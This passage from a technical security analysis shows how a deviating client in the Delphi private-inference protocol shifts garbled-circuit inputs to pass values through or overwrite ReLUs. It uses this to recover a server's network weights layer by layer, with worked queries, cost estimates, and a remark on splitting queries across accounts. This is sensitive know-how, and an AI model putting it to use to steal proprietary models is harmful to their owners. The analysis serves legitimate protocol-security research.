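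A year later, *Efficient Multi-Party Computation*, by Genkin, Ishai and Polychroniadou, gave a general method for proving such results. The method first rewrites the protocol so that the messages a cheating party receives before the last round depend only on random numbers. A simulator can then generate these messages without the honest parties' inputs. It computes the difference between what the cheating party should have sent and what that party actually sent, which is the number the cheating party adds to the wire.

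The same subtraction works for the client's inputs to Delphi's circuit. The server's mask s makes y uniformly random, so the difference d = y − y′ carries no information about u, whatever rule the client uses to change y to y′. The client can shift the hidden value by a known amount, but it can't make that amount depend on the value.

Delphi's client can overwrite a hidden value using two fixed numbers. Adding a fixed number to an unknown value doesn't erase it, but the ReLU does if the first number pushes the value far enough into the negative range. The ReLU then outputs zero, and the second number sets the new value. Genkin and colleagues consider a stronger attack that would have the same effect on an addition gate. The attacker adds −a − b to the result of a + b, which forces the result to zero and lets the attacker set it to anything. They do not allow this attack on addition gates,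 and their constructions do not protect against it.

The 2014 theorem does not cover all of Delphi. It applies to protocols that are secure even against unlimited computing power, given ideal oblivious transfer if they use it, whereas Delphi relies on homomorphic encryption and garbled circuits. The theorem also covers only additions and multiplications, while ReLU needs a comparison. Blanton, Murphy and Yuan, in *Efficiently Compiling Secure Computation Protocols From Passive to Active Security*, point out that practical comparison protocols on shares use other operations too, such as revealing a masked intermediate value. They extend the framework to some of these operations, but only with an honest majority, which a two-party protocol lacks if one party cheats.

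The additional operations can make additive tampering more harmful. A protocol may hide a bit b by combining it with a random bit t and then reveal the result. Blanton and colleagues warn that this no longer hides b if an attacker has shifted it to a value other than 0 or 1. For example, the usual formula for combining the two bits is b + t − 2bt. If b has become 5, the result is 5 when t is 0 and −4 when t is 1, and either result reveals b. Postponing all checks to the end of a computation is therefore not always safe. Delphi avoids this particular problem because it hides its activations with masks drawn from the whole range modulo p.

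Blanton and colleagues report a proof that BMR garbling, in which several parties build the garbled circuit together, is secure up to additive attacks. In Delphi, the server builds the circuit alone, but a direct argument establishes most of the same result. Any number below p that the client enters for y equals y − d for some d, and any number it enters for r2 equals r2 + e for some e, so the shifts d and e describe every such pair of inputs.

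Inside the garbled circuit, the client has less power than an additive attacker because it holds only one label per wire and cannot produce the other. It therefore can't flip individual bits of the comparison, as it could in the Boolean version of GMW, where the parties share every wire. Delphi's client can add values only at the ReLU's input and output, which is enough for both pass-through and overwriting.

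This description doesn't cover every deviation. The numbers from 0 to 100 take seven bits to write, but seven bits can also represent 101 to 127, and the effect of entering one of those larger numbers depends on how the circuit reduces its inputs. The client could also send malformed ciphertexts. A proof that the client can only cause shifts would have to cover both cases.

### Quadratic and other activations

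Pass-through needs a region where the activation function has slope 1, and overwriting needs one where it is flat. ReLU has both, each covering half the range. *SEEK* suggests that its attack also works on other functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU6, which is ReLU capped at 6, and leaky ReLU, which gives negative numbers a small slope instead of setting them to zero. But with ReLU6, pass-through works only if u lies in a window of width 6, and leaky ReLU has no flat region, so a large negative shift does not erase u completely. Swish is a smooth function that is close to a straight line over part of its range, and the client can shift the value into that part.

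Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, is no harder for the client to handle. In *SEEK*, the client adds a large negative shift to every value except the one of interest, so that max-pooling always keeps that one.

The optional quadratic activations in Delphi are a harder case. Delphi evaluates them with multiplication triples, which are random numbers and their products that the two parties hold as additive shares. Such a layer contains only additions and multiplications, so it is closer to the 2014 theorem than a garbled ReLU is. The client can still shift its shares, but for q(u) = au² + bu + k with a ≠ 0, the result is

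q(u + d) + e = au² + (b + 2ad)u + (ad² + bd + k + e).

The client can change the second and third terms as it likes, but no choice of d and e removes au², so the result is never a constant or simply u. A quadratic has no zero region, and the client cannot overwrite it or pass a value through it as it can with ReLU.

This does not make the weights behind a quadratic layer safe. Suppose only the last linear layer follows, and the client submits the same x twice, once with a shift e after the activation and once without. The outputs differ by

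L2·(q(u) + e) − L2·q(u) = L2·e.

The unknown activation cancels, leaving L2 applied to a vector the client chose. A similar subtraction removes the squared term in u, since q(u + d) − q(u − d) = 4adu + 2bd. Both methods need two queries, whereas ReLU needs only one. They also require every layer after the quadratic one to be either linear or a ReLU layer that the client can pass through. A second quadratic layer later in the network breaks the simple cancellation.

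Delphi's tools help the operator choose the number of quadratic layers based on accuracy and speed. Lehmkuhl and colleagues describe a planner that takes a minimum accuracy and searches for a network that mixes the two activations. In their published code, the operator sets how many activation layers to approximate, and the search chooses which ones. If the accuracy is too low, the operator reruns the search with a lower number. On ResNet-32, the planner's fastest network lost less than 2% accuracy.

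In the same experiments, Lehmkuhl and colleagues replaced ReLUs with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and accuracy fell by more than 10%. Pass-through makes the same replacement while the protocol is running. The drop in accuracy doesn't matter to a client trying to recover the weights, because the replacement makes the network's output depend on them in a much simpler way.

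## Recovering the weights from the last layer to the first

Pass-through turns the example network into the single matrix L2·L1, which the client can recover in two queries. Knowing this product is not enough to copy the network, because many pairs of layers have the same product. If L2 were the identity matrix and L1 were [[−4, 1], [9, −4]], the pass-through outputs would be the same, but the honest prediction for (1, 0) would be (0, 9) instead of (2, 6). The client therefore has to learn at least one of the two layers separately.

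Overwriting lets the client learn the last layer. The client can then calculate backwards through that layer to recover the one before it, and so on back to the first. This procedure follows from Delphi's messages and the two shifts. It agrees with the outline in the slides by Srinivasan and colleagues, though the slides show only pass-through. Overwriting comes from *SEEK*, which uses it to set any layer's input to convenient values.

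### The last layer

Suppose the network has k linear layers, and layer i multiplies its input by a matrix L_i and adds a bias b_i. The client overwrites the last hidden activation with a vector v of its choice, so the prediction becomes

L_k·v + b_k.

If v is zero, the prediction is the bias. If v is a unit vector, with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, the prediction is column j of L_k plus the bias, so the client subtracts the bias to get the column. For a layer with n inputs, the client can recover every weight and bias with n unit vectors and one zero vector. The client can submit any picture in these queries.

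Any n linearly independent vectors would work as well as the unit vectors, but fewer would not generally be enough. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, prove this for a linear layer whose output the client sees directly. If the client has tried only n − 1 vectors, some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and the layer could act differently along that direction without changing any of the answers. Kim and Lee use the same zero and unit vectors to attack a related design, in which the client decrypts each layer's output in shuffled order.

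### Earlier layers

For an earlier layer i, the client overwrites the layer's input with v, which produces the hidden pre-activation

u = L_i·v + b_i.

It then passes u through the next ReLU and does the same at all later ones. The remaining layers now act as a single linear map, and the output is

A·u + β, with A = L_k·…·L_{i+1}.

The vector β collects the effects of the later biases. The client already knows these layers, so it can calculate both A and β.

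The matrix A has one row per output score and one column per neuron in layer i. With ten scores and 64 neurons, the client would have ten equations for 64 unknowns. It therefore keeps only ten activations and overwrites the other 54 with zero, which leaves ten equations for ten entries of u that it can solve. It repeats the query with the same v and different neurons until it has all of u, which takes seven queries. It then moves on to the next v.

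Once the client knows u for the zero vector and for every unit vector, it has the layer's biases and every column of its weight matrix. The client doesn't need to overwrite the first layer's input, because it can submit the zero vector and the unit vectors as x.

The client solves for the layers from last to first, but it can run the queries in any order and store the outputs until it has them all. This works because the choice of v and of the neurons to let through does not usually depend on earlier results. An unlucky choice of neurons may force the client to run some extra queries later.

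### The example network in four queries

The example network has two scores and two hidden neurons, so the client can let both neurons through at once. It has no biases, so the client can also skip the zero vectors. The four queries below use c = 25, and d and e are again the shifts before and after the ReLU.

| Query | Input x | d | e | Hidden input to L2 | Client's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
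| 1 | (0, 0) | (−25, −25) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (−25, −25) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (25, 25) | (−25, −25) | (2, −3) | (−4, 9) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (25, 25) | (−25, −25) | (−1, 1) | (1, −4) |

With the masks from the honest run, the client runs query 1 by entering (48, 47) in place of y = (23, 22) and (5, 9) in place of r2 = (4, 9). The circuit sets both neurons to zero and adds (5, 9), so the server receives (5, 9). The server returns L2·(5, 9) + (40, 10) = (63, 16), and the client subtracts y2 = (62, 13) to get (1, 3). In practice, both parties would draw new masks for every query, which would change the messages but not the outputs.

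The first two outputs are the columns of L2, so L2 = [[1, 2], [3, −1]]. In query 3, the client calls the unknown pre-activations a and b. It knows that

a + 2b = −4 and 3a − b = 9.

The second equation gives b = 3a − 9. Substituting this into the first gives 7a = 14, so a = 2 and b = −3, which form the first column of L1. For query 4, the right-hand sides are 1 and −4, and the solution (−1, 1) is the second column.

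The client now has all eight weights, including the −3 that an honest client could not distinguish from −40. It can check the result with an ordinary query. For the input (1, 1), the recovered layers give a pre-activation of (1, −2), an activation of (1, 0) and a prediction of (1, 3). The server's answer should match this prediction.

### Sign, scale and position

The client recovers the weights that the server uses, each with the correct sign, size and position. Black-box extraction cannot do this even with unlimited queries. Suppose the server doubles the first row of L1, making it (4, −2), and halves the first column of L2, making it (0.5, 1.5). Because ReLU(2u) = 2·ReLU(u), every prediction stays the same. But a client that overwrites the hidden activation with (1, 0) gets (1, 3) from the original network and (0.5, 1.5) from the changed one.

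Predictions alone also don't reveal the order of the hidden neurons, since swapping two neurons along with their weights changes no prediction. In Delphi, each neuron has a fixed place in the vectors y and r2, so the client knows which neuron it is shifting. For these reasons, *SEEK* classifies extracting every parameter as impossible for an ordinary prediction service but possible for a hybrid protocol.

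The client can build a working copy without knowing the neurons' original scale and order, but it needs their signs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, search for inputs at which a neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. The slope of the network's output changes at such a point, and the change reveals the neuron's row of weights up to an unknown factor. The client can compensate for a positive factor in the next layer, but a negative factor makes the copied neuron active exactly where the original is inactive.

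In networks whose layers narrow from input to output, Carlini and colleagues can often determine the sign by constructing an input that moves a single hidden neuron up or down. In general, they have to try all 2^n sign combinations for a layer with n neurons, so computation grows exponentially even though the number of queries grows only linearly. With pass-through, the client doesn't have to search, because a negative pre-activation reaches the linear system as a negative number.

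Black-box attackers also have little control over the inner layers. On average, half of the neurons in a hidden layer output zero for a given input, and a neuron that outputs zero reveals nothing about its outgoing weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore have to combine partial results from many inputs. A client that can overwrite activations can instead set the neuron it wants to examine to 1.

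### Convolutions and pooling

A convolution has far fewer unknowns than a full matrix of the same size. For example, a layer might take a row of ten pixels and compute each output as 2 times the left neighbour, minus the pixel itself, plus 3 times the right neighbour. As a matrix, this layer has 100 entries, but only the three numbers 2, −1 and 3 are unknown. If the client inputs a 1 at position 5 and zeros elsewhere, the outputs at positions 4, 5 and 6 are 3, −1 and 2, so the client learns the whole kernel (the repeated group of weights) from a single input vector.

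In an image network, each layer has several channels, with one kernel for every pair of input and output channels. Kim and Lee tested a ResNet-20 in which six layers have 16 output channels. Each output channel has 144 weights, nine for each of 16 input channels, so each of these layers has 2,304 weights. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the equivalent matrix has more than 268 million entries.

To recover such a layer, the client sets one pixel to 1 in one input channel. The nine weights of each kernel then appear around the same place in all 16 output channels, which gives 144 unknown values. The client lets these through in groups as before. It repeats the process for each input channel, and once with an all-zero input to recover the biases. All positions in an output channel share one bias, so there are only 16 to find.

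The client can also set pixels to 1 at regular intervals, as *SEEK* does. If the spacing equals the width of the kernel, the copies of the kernel don't overlap, and each weight appears in many places. The client can let all copies of a weight through together and treat them as one unknown. Together, the copies usually have a larger effect on the output than a single copy, which helps against rounding errors.

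Average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their mean, is linear, and Srinivasan and colleagues list it as such. The client can treat it as part of the next matrix, and its weights are already known. If the pooling covers four values, the client overwrites all four with 1 so that the next layer receives a 1. *SEEK* also counts normalisation layers as linear, since they only scale and shift each value once training is over. Consecutive linear layers merge into one, so the client recovers the weights with this scaling already applied. It cannot separate the two, but it doesn't need to, because the server applies only their combination.

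Max-pooling slows the recovery because the client can let only one value in each group through. With groups of four, it can examine at most a quarter of the neurons in one query. If the groups overlap, one value can appear in several outputs. *SEEK* shifts all of these outputs together, and the client can likewise represent them as a single unknown in the linear system. Overwriting still works because the client's mask enters the circuit after the pooling.

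### Knowing the architecture

To calculate A, the client needs to know how the layers are connected. Xu and colleagues assume that both parties know the architecture, and Yu and colleagues treat the architecture and the data dimensions as public. Carlini and colleagues make the same assumption for their black-box attack.

A client cannot tell from the layer sizes that Delphi reveals whether a layer is a convolution or how large its kernels are. A client that doesn't know this can treat the layer as a full matrix. The zeros and repeated values in the first few columns will reveal the kernel and its stride. This approach requires more queries at the start.

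A hidden skip connection, which carries an activation past one or more layers, is more serious because a client that doesn't know about it solves the wrong equations and gets wrong weights. The client can test for one by overwriting a complete layer and changing x. If the prediction changes, a skip connection must bypass that layer, because otherwise nothing from before the layer could reach the output.

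A known skip connection is only a minor complication. In ResNets, a typical block computes ReLU(L·g + D·h), where h is the activation that enters the block, g is an activation inside it, and D is either the identity or a matrix with its own weights. Setting h to zero and g to a unit vector isolates a column of L, and setting g to zero and h to a unit vector isolates a column of D. *SEEK* recovers both kinds of weights in ResNet-18.

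### Exact scores or only a label

Solving the linear system requires the numerical output of the last layer, which the client gets in Delphi because the server sends its final share in the clear. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) presents an attack that manipulates predictions with fewer queries and similarly requires the client's output to equal that of the last linear layer.

Some services return probabilities instead of scores. The logarithms of two probabilities differ by the same amount as the corresponding scores, so the client still learns all differences between scores. It gets one fewer equation from each query and can't detect a constant added to all scores.

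*SEEK* addresses the case where the client gets only the name of the winning class, which leaves the linear system without a right-hand side. The protocol needs another circuit to find the largest score, and the client can shift the inputs to that circuit too. The client first looks for shifts that make two classes tie. Then it changes one hidden neuron and tests whether the two classes still tie.

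In the example network, the input x = (1, 0) gives hidden pre-activations (2, −3) and scores (2, 6). The client raises the first score until the winning class changes, and finds that an increase of 4 produces a tie at (6, 6). It can recognise the tie because adding 1 to either score makes that class win. The client then adds a number η to the second hidden neuron before the ReLU. As long as η is at most 3, the neuron's output remains zero and the tie holds. With η = 4, the neuron outputs 1, the scores become (8, 5), and adding 1 to the second score no longer makes the second class win. Since the tie holds up to η = 3 and breaks at η = 4, the pre-activation must be −3.

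For a positive pre-activation, the client subtracts η before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. The two shifts cancel until η exceeds the hidden value. The first neuron's value is 2, so the tie breaks at η = 3.

This method doesn't require knowing any other layer, so the client can recover the layers in any order. It needs many more queries because each hidden value takes a search to find. *SEEK* tested it on a PyTorch implementation of ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters. The average relative error was about 0.004% for weights and 0.0007% for biases. In a real protocol, the hidden values are whole numbers, so a successful search could find the exact value.

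The last layer is an exception because adding the same number to all scores doesn't change which score is highest. From labels, the client can therefore learn only the differences between rows. For the columns (1, 3) and (2, −1) of L2, it would learn −2 and 3, the first entry minus the second. One constant per column and one for the bias remain unknown, but the client doesn't need them to build a copy that reproduces only labels.

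Adding noise to the scores makes the equations inexact but does not remove the information. Xue and colleagues add noise to the scores and to internal features to hinder the manipulation of predictions. They warn that a client could average out zero-mean noise, and propose noise with a nonzero mean in the last two layers. A nonzero mean may not help much against weight recovery. If the mean is the same in every query, it acts like an additional bias, and the client removes it by subtracting the averaged output for the zero vector.

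### A system with one solution

The client can solve for a group of neurons only if no two sets of values produce the same output. For a square system, this means the determinant of the matrix must not be zero. In the example, the matrix is L2, whose determinant is −7. If the protocol does not round between layers, the client can solve the equations modulo p, in which case the determinant must not be a multiple of p.

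If a group has no unique solution, the client can choose different neurons or a smaller group. A narrow layer later in the network limits the group size. For example, when all values must pass through a layer with four neurons, ten scores contain at most four independent pieces of information, so the client should let through no more than four neurons at a time.

Sometimes even a single neuron seems to have no effect. Suppose it feeds two neurons in the next layer, each with weight 2, and these reach the only score with weights 1 and −1. With pass-through at both, their contributions cancel:

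1·2 + (−1)·2 = 0.

If the client overwrites one of the two with zero, the neuron affects the score with a factor of 2 or −2. The client can isolate any single path through the later layers in the same way. The method fails for a neuron only if every path from it to the output contains a weight of zero. Such a neuron never affects a prediction, so a copy of the network works equally well without it.

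### Keeping values in range

Pass-through fails when a pre-activation lies outside the range for which the client chose its shift. Because the client solves for several unknowns in one system of equations, one wrong value from such a failure can make the solution wrong for the whole group. If the client does not notice, it will also use the wrong weights to calculate A for all earlier layers.

The danger grows with the number of ReLUs the client passes through, because negative values now continue to the next layer, where the sums can be larger than any the operator planned for. However, the client's test vectors have very few nonzero entries, so the first sums are usually small. The client also knows the weights of every layer after the one under examination, so it can calculate the range of possible values there.

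It can also keep the values small. With d = c − b and e = −c, where b is a bias it already knows, the client passes through the pre-activation without the bias:

ReLU(Lv + b + c − b) − c = Lv.

If the values are still too large, the client can let fewer neurons through at a time.

### Rounding across many layers

Fixed-point protocols drop a few bits between layers, and the client may need those bits to tell two weights apart. Suppose the scale factor is 8 and the unknown stored weight is −3. The client sets the layer's input to 1, stored as 8, so the product is −24 and truncation gives −3. The next layer multiplies this by a known stored weight of 5, and the result, −15, becomes −2 after truncation. But an unknown weight of −2 would have led to −10, which also becomes −2.

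The client can solve this problem with a larger test value. If it sets the input to 10 instead of 1, a weight of −3 gives −19 and a weight of −2 gives −13. The range of allowed values limits this method. Alternatively, the client can add a small number t before the second truncation. The result changes from −2 to −1 at t = 7 if the value was −15, and at t = 2 if it was −10. Finding the t where the result changes reveals the lost bits, but takes a few more queries.

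With more layers, every truncation adds an error of less than one unit, and later weights multiply and combine these errors. Solving the equations can enlarge them further if the determinant is close to zero. The client can still recover each weight exactly if its total error stays below half a unit, because stored weights are whole numbers and the client can round to the nearest one. Kim and Lee prove that rounding to a known grid removes any noise smaller than half the grid spacing. They also show that no deterministic method can guarantee exact recovery if the noise may exceed this limit. In their attack, where each layer's output reached the client directly, they recovered the sorted entries of every column in all 21 layers of ResNet-20 without error.

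Exact rounding also stops errors from accumulating across recovered layers. Carlini and colleagues work with real numbers and recover layers from first to last. They report that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make it impossible to reconstruct the third. They therefore have to refine each layer before continuing. The Delphi client rounds its estimates to the exact whole numbers before using a layer to calculate A.

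If the errors exceed half a unit, some weights will be wrong, and the mistakes will spread to earlier layers. The depth at which this happens depends on the network's weights, the scale factor and the size of p. *SEEK* says the attack in *MUSE* works on networks of at most ten layers, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues claim in their slides to have tested networks 100 times deeper than those in the best black-box attack. For very deep networks, the client can use the tie test from *SEEK*, even if it receives exact scores. That test only has to detect whether the output changes, so errors from other layers don't accumulate in the recovered weight.

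## How many queries the recovery needs

Each query gives the client one number per output score, and each number is one linear equation for the unknown weights. For a network with P weights and m output scores, the client therefore needs about

P / m

queries.

This count follows from the layer-by-layer procedure. For a layer with n inputs and h neurons, the client has to find h pre-activations for each of n + 1 test vectors. One query yields m of them, so the layer takes

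(n + 1) · ⌈h/m⌉

queries, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The layer has (n + 1)·h weights and biases, so apart from the rounding, the client needs one query for every m unknowns. Adding up the layers gives P/m for the whole network, if P includes the biases. The example network has eight weights, two scores and no biases, and the client recovered it in 8/2 = 4 queries.

In a convolution, each kernel weight counts only once toward P. The 16-channel layer described earlier has 2,304 weights and 16 biases. With ten scores, the client needs 15 queries for the 144 weights of one input channel, 240 for all 16 channels, and two more for the biases. The total of 242 is close to 2,320/10 = 232.

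Depth does not appear in the formula. A value from the first layer has to pass through every later ReLU, but the client makes all the necessary shifts within the same query. A deeper network needs more queries mainly because it has more weights. The client may also need extra queries to recover bits lost to rounding, and that loss grows with depth. A narrow later layer also raises the count, because the client can pass fewer neurons' values through it at a time.

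The client can sometimes do better than P/m. Suppose it knows that all weights in the example network lie between −4 and 4. It overwrites the hidden activation with (1, 9) and gets

L2·(1, 9) = (19, −6).

Only one pair of weights in that range fits each number: 19 = 1 + 9·2 and −6 = 3 + 9·(−1). One query therefore reveals both columns of L2. The client then submits (1, 9) and passes both neurons through. The output is (5, −27), which gives the pre-activations −7 = 2 + 9·(−1) and 6 = −3 + 9·1, so two queries are enough to recover all eight weights.

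Packing weights like this requires the packed value to be less than p, and truncation between layers makes it harder. With a prime of about 20 bits, one value can hold at most two 8-bit weights, so packing would at best halve the number of queries.

### The reported comparison

Srinivasan and colleagues report that their attack needs 24 to 312 times fewer queries than the black-box attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2020. They give no formula or list of networks for this range, but P/m reproduces it.

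The table lists the six networks on which Carlini and colleagues tested their attack. The name 784-32-1 stands for 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and one output. All six networks have a single output, so by the formula the Delphi client needs one query per weight. The last column is the ratio between the two attacks' query counts.

| Network | Weights | Black-box queries | Black-box queries per weight |
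|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 ≈ 602,000 | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 ≈ 2,966,000 | 30 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 ≈ 371,000 | 92 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 ≈ 228,000 | 206 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 2^17.1 ≈ 140,000 | 227 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2^16.0 ≈ 65,500 | 312 |

The lowest and highest ratios match the ends of the reported range. Carlini and colleagues print 420 as the weight count for 10-20-20-1, which must be a slip, because the layer sizes give 200 + 400 + 20 = 620. A count of 420 would give a ratio of 334. The match with the reported range shows that Srinivasan and colleagues left out the biases, since including the smallest network's 21 biases would lower its ratio to 284. It does not show whether they ran their attack on these six networks or calculated the ratios.

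Srinivasan and colleagues also report that their attack recovers the weights exactly and that the number of queries it needs depends on the number of parameters, not on depth. They evaluated it on networks 100 times deeper and with 60 times the parameters. The largest network in the table has about 100,000 weights, and the deepest has three hidden layers. If the comparison is with these networks, the new ones had about 6 million weights and 300 hidden layers, which is far deeper than the ten-layer limit given in *SEEK*.

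Exactness makes little difference here, because the largest weight error in Carlini and colleagues' attack on the 784-32-1 network is below one billionth, once the unknown scale of each neuron is accounted for. Precision does affect the query count, though. An older attack in their comparison needed half as many queries for this network, but its largest weight error was about 0.3.

### Searching for the point where a neuron switches

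A black-box attacker uses most of its queries to find critical points, which are inputs where a neuron's pre-activation is zero, and to measure the network around them.

In the example network, suppose the attacker submits inputs of the form (t, 1) and reads the first score. Around t = 0.4, both hidden neurons are off and the score doesn't change with t. Around t = 1, the score rises by 2 for every unit of t. The slopes differ, so a neuron must switch between these two points. The attacker measures the slope at the midpoint, keeps the half in which the slope changes, and repeats. The search converges on t = 0.5, where the first neuron's pre-activation, 2t − 1, is zero. Measuring each slope takes two queries, so 20 halvings take about 40 queries and leave an interval less than a millionth wide.

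A faster method extends the straight lines on either side and calculates where they meet. The attacker still has to check that no other neuron switches in between.

For each input, the attacker compares the slopes on the two sides of the critical point (0.5, 1). The slopes differ by 2 for the first input and by −1 for the second. These differences are the neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its unknown effect on the score, so the attacker learns only the ratio of the weights. The Delphi client gets the actual weights of both hidden neurons with one query per input.

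The search is harder in a deeper network because a random line crosses critical points from every layer, and the attacker cannot tell at first which layer a point belongs to. Carlini and colleagues collect enough points to have at least two for every neuron, which takes well over N·log N points for N neurons. They then try to recover a first-layer neuron from each point. Points that belong to the same first-layer neuron give the same row of weights, while points from deeper layers give inconsistent results. After recovering a layer, the attacker repeats the procedure for the next one, whose inputs it doesn't control directly.

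This overhead probably explains why the ratio is highest for the smallest network. The attacker has to find critical points for every neuron, and the queries this takes are spread over only ten incoming weights per neuron in 10-10-10-1, compared with 784 in 784-32-1.

Additional output scores also help a black-box attacker less. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, examine how all scores change when one neuron switches. The changes form a matrix

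Δ = c·rᵀ,

where r is proportional to the neuron's row of weights as seen from the input and c holds its effects on the scores. Every row of Δ points in the same direction, so additional scores are mostly repeated measurements of r. Combining them reduces numerical error at no extra cost in queries, and the gain is clearest with 32-bit arithmetic. For the Delphi client, a tenth score provides a tenth independent equation and lets one more unknown neuron through.

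### Black-box attacks since 2020

The query counts for the 2020 attack leave out its search over sign combinations, which is impossible for wide layers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) avoids this search by making a small change to the input that strongly affects one neuron and hardly affects the others. The change reaches the output only if the neuron is on, because otherwise its ReLU blocks it. Repeating this at about 200 points usually reveals the neuron's sign.

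The method was tested on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The network has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, whereas the older method would have had to search 2^256 combinations per layer.

This result covers only the signs. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment assumed the rest of each weight row was already known, although the available method for recovering it failed in practice beyond the third hidden layer. According to the paper, the method failed because the equations at a critical point in deeper layers often do not determine all the weights, and because the attacker can mistake a neuron from a later layer for one in the layer under attack.

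Liu and colleagues corrected for both problems and carried out the first complete extraction in polynomial time. One of their targets had 784 inputs, eight hidden layers of eight neurons and one output, for a total of 6,728 weights. The attack took 2^27.44 queries for the weight rows and 2^26.77 for the signs, about 297 million in total, or 44,000 per weight. It still missed a few important weights, and the copy was accurate on only about 75% of the inputs tested. For the same network, Delphi's client would need about 6,700 queries by the formula, plus any extra queries needed to handle rounding across the eight layers.

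*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption in these attacks that the attacker knows the number and width of the layers, and recovers both along with the weights. The attack guesses a layer's width, continues the extraction, and looks for patterns in the results that distinguish a correct guess from a wrong one. A Delphi client doesn't need this step because the protocol reveals the layer sizes.

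Their largest reported example is a 784-64-64-10 network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Recovering its 54,912 weights took between 2^23.0 and 2^23.7 queries, or 8.4 to 13.6 million. The formula gives about 5,500 queries for the Delphi client, so their example took roughly 1,500 to 2,500 times as many.

Shen and colleagues reran the 2020 attack on three of its original networks and needed more queries than Carlini and colleagues had reported. For 10-20-20-1, they needed 2^18.8 queries instead of 2^17.1, which raises the ratio from 227 to 736, well outside the range of 24 to 312.

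Attackers can now also work from labels alone. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted networks for MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random test inputs.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed two CIFAR-10 networks and reached 56% and 58% agreement. This comparison excludes those results because the reconstruction used hidden activations, slopes and true weights that a black-box attacker would not have.

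Almost all of this progress depends on very precise outputs. The attacker measures slopes by submitting inputs that are extremely close together, and rounding can hide the difference between the outputs. Carlini and colleagues assume 64-bit arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues call floating-point imprecision the main limit on their complete extraction. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the polynomial-time attacks do not apply to its larger convolutional networks, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

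Delphi's fixed-point numbers are poorly suited to such measurements. With a scale factor of 8, different input values are at least 0.125 apart. A real system would use a larger factor, but a prime of about 20 bits still leaves much less precision than 64-bit arithmetic. The published black-box counts are based on more precise outputs than a Delphi client might get. The shifts use whole numbers and don't need that precision, so the true gap in query counts could be larger.

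The 2021 ratio of 24 to 312 is therefore historical. It compares the client's attack with one black-box method on six small networks. Newer black-box methods work on deeper networks with fewer assumptions, but they still need far more than P/m queries.

### Time and traffic for one network

The CIFAR-10 network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues used is large enough for a realistic estimate. It has 1,247,744 weights, calculated from its layer sizes, and returns ten scores per query, so the client needs about 125,000 queries.

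At the 13 seconds and 350 megabytes per query that Lehmkuhl and colleagues report for Delphi's online phase on ResNet-32, simple arithmetic gives:

- 125,000 × 13 seconds ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 19 days
- 125,000 × 350 megabytes ≈ 44 terabytes

This estimate combines the weight count of one network with the resources needed to run another, so it gives only the order of magnitude. The CIFAR-10 network has 2,048 hidden neurons, far fewer than a convolutional network like ResNet-32, so its garbled circuits would be correspondingly smaller. However, the estimate leaves out preprocessing.

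The client needs far fewer queries when the operator returns a score for every class than when it returns only a few. Lehmkuhl and colleagues ran their benchmark on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. If the network above had 100 scores, the client would need about 12,700 queries, which would take less than two days and 4.5 terabytes at the same rates.

For a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters and the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, the formula gives just under 60,000 queries. Mo and colleagues report that preprocessing each query takes 1,080 seconds of encrypted linear algebra and 41 gigabytes of garbled circuits. For all the queries, the linear algebra would take two years, and the server would have to send about 2.4 petabytes of garbled circuits.

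The client can finish sooner by running queries in parallel, because it can choose nearly all of them in advance. It can also split the queries across several accounts and combine the results, so a limit on queries per account only helps if the operator can prevent one person from opening many accounts. Neither method changes the total traffic, which the operator can see even though the shifts are hidden.

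A client that already knows part of the network needs far fewer queries. Suppose the company took a public network with the layer sizes of the CIFAR-10 example and retrained only its last layer. That layer has 256 inputs, so the client needs 257 queries, including one for the biases. At 13 seconds and 350 megabytes per query, the recovery takes 56 minutes and 90 gigabytes.

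## Which messages leak and which do not

For all these queries, the client only needs to deviate by entering altered numbers when it requests labels for the garbled circuit. Delphi gives it other chances to deviate, because in every query the client also sends encrypted masks, a masked input, its choices in the oblivious transfers and the output of each garbled circuit. It also creates the encryption keys and receives the server's last share at the end. To stop the attack, an operator has to know which of these messages can leak weights and what a check on each would have to establish.

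### Keys and encrypted masks

The client generates a key pair and sends the server the public key, along with extra keys that let the server move numbers around inside a ciphertext. It then sends Enc(r), the encryption of a vector r. An honest client draws r at random, but a deviating client can choose any vector.

An obvious choice is r = (1, 0), which selects the first column of L1. The client receives y = (2, −3) + s. If y is (22, 27), the column could be (2, −3) with s = (20, 30), or (2, −40) with s = (20, 67). The server draws s uniformly, so both are equally likely, and the client learns nothing about the column.

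With r = (0, 0), the client gets y = s and so learns the server's mask. This doesn't help either, because the server uses s to compute z = Lx + s, and the client sees z only as labels, which are random strings. In the last layer, the client sees the server's share, but the mask only lets it calculate the prediction it would get anyway. The client also gives up its privacy, because an all-zero r no longer hides x.

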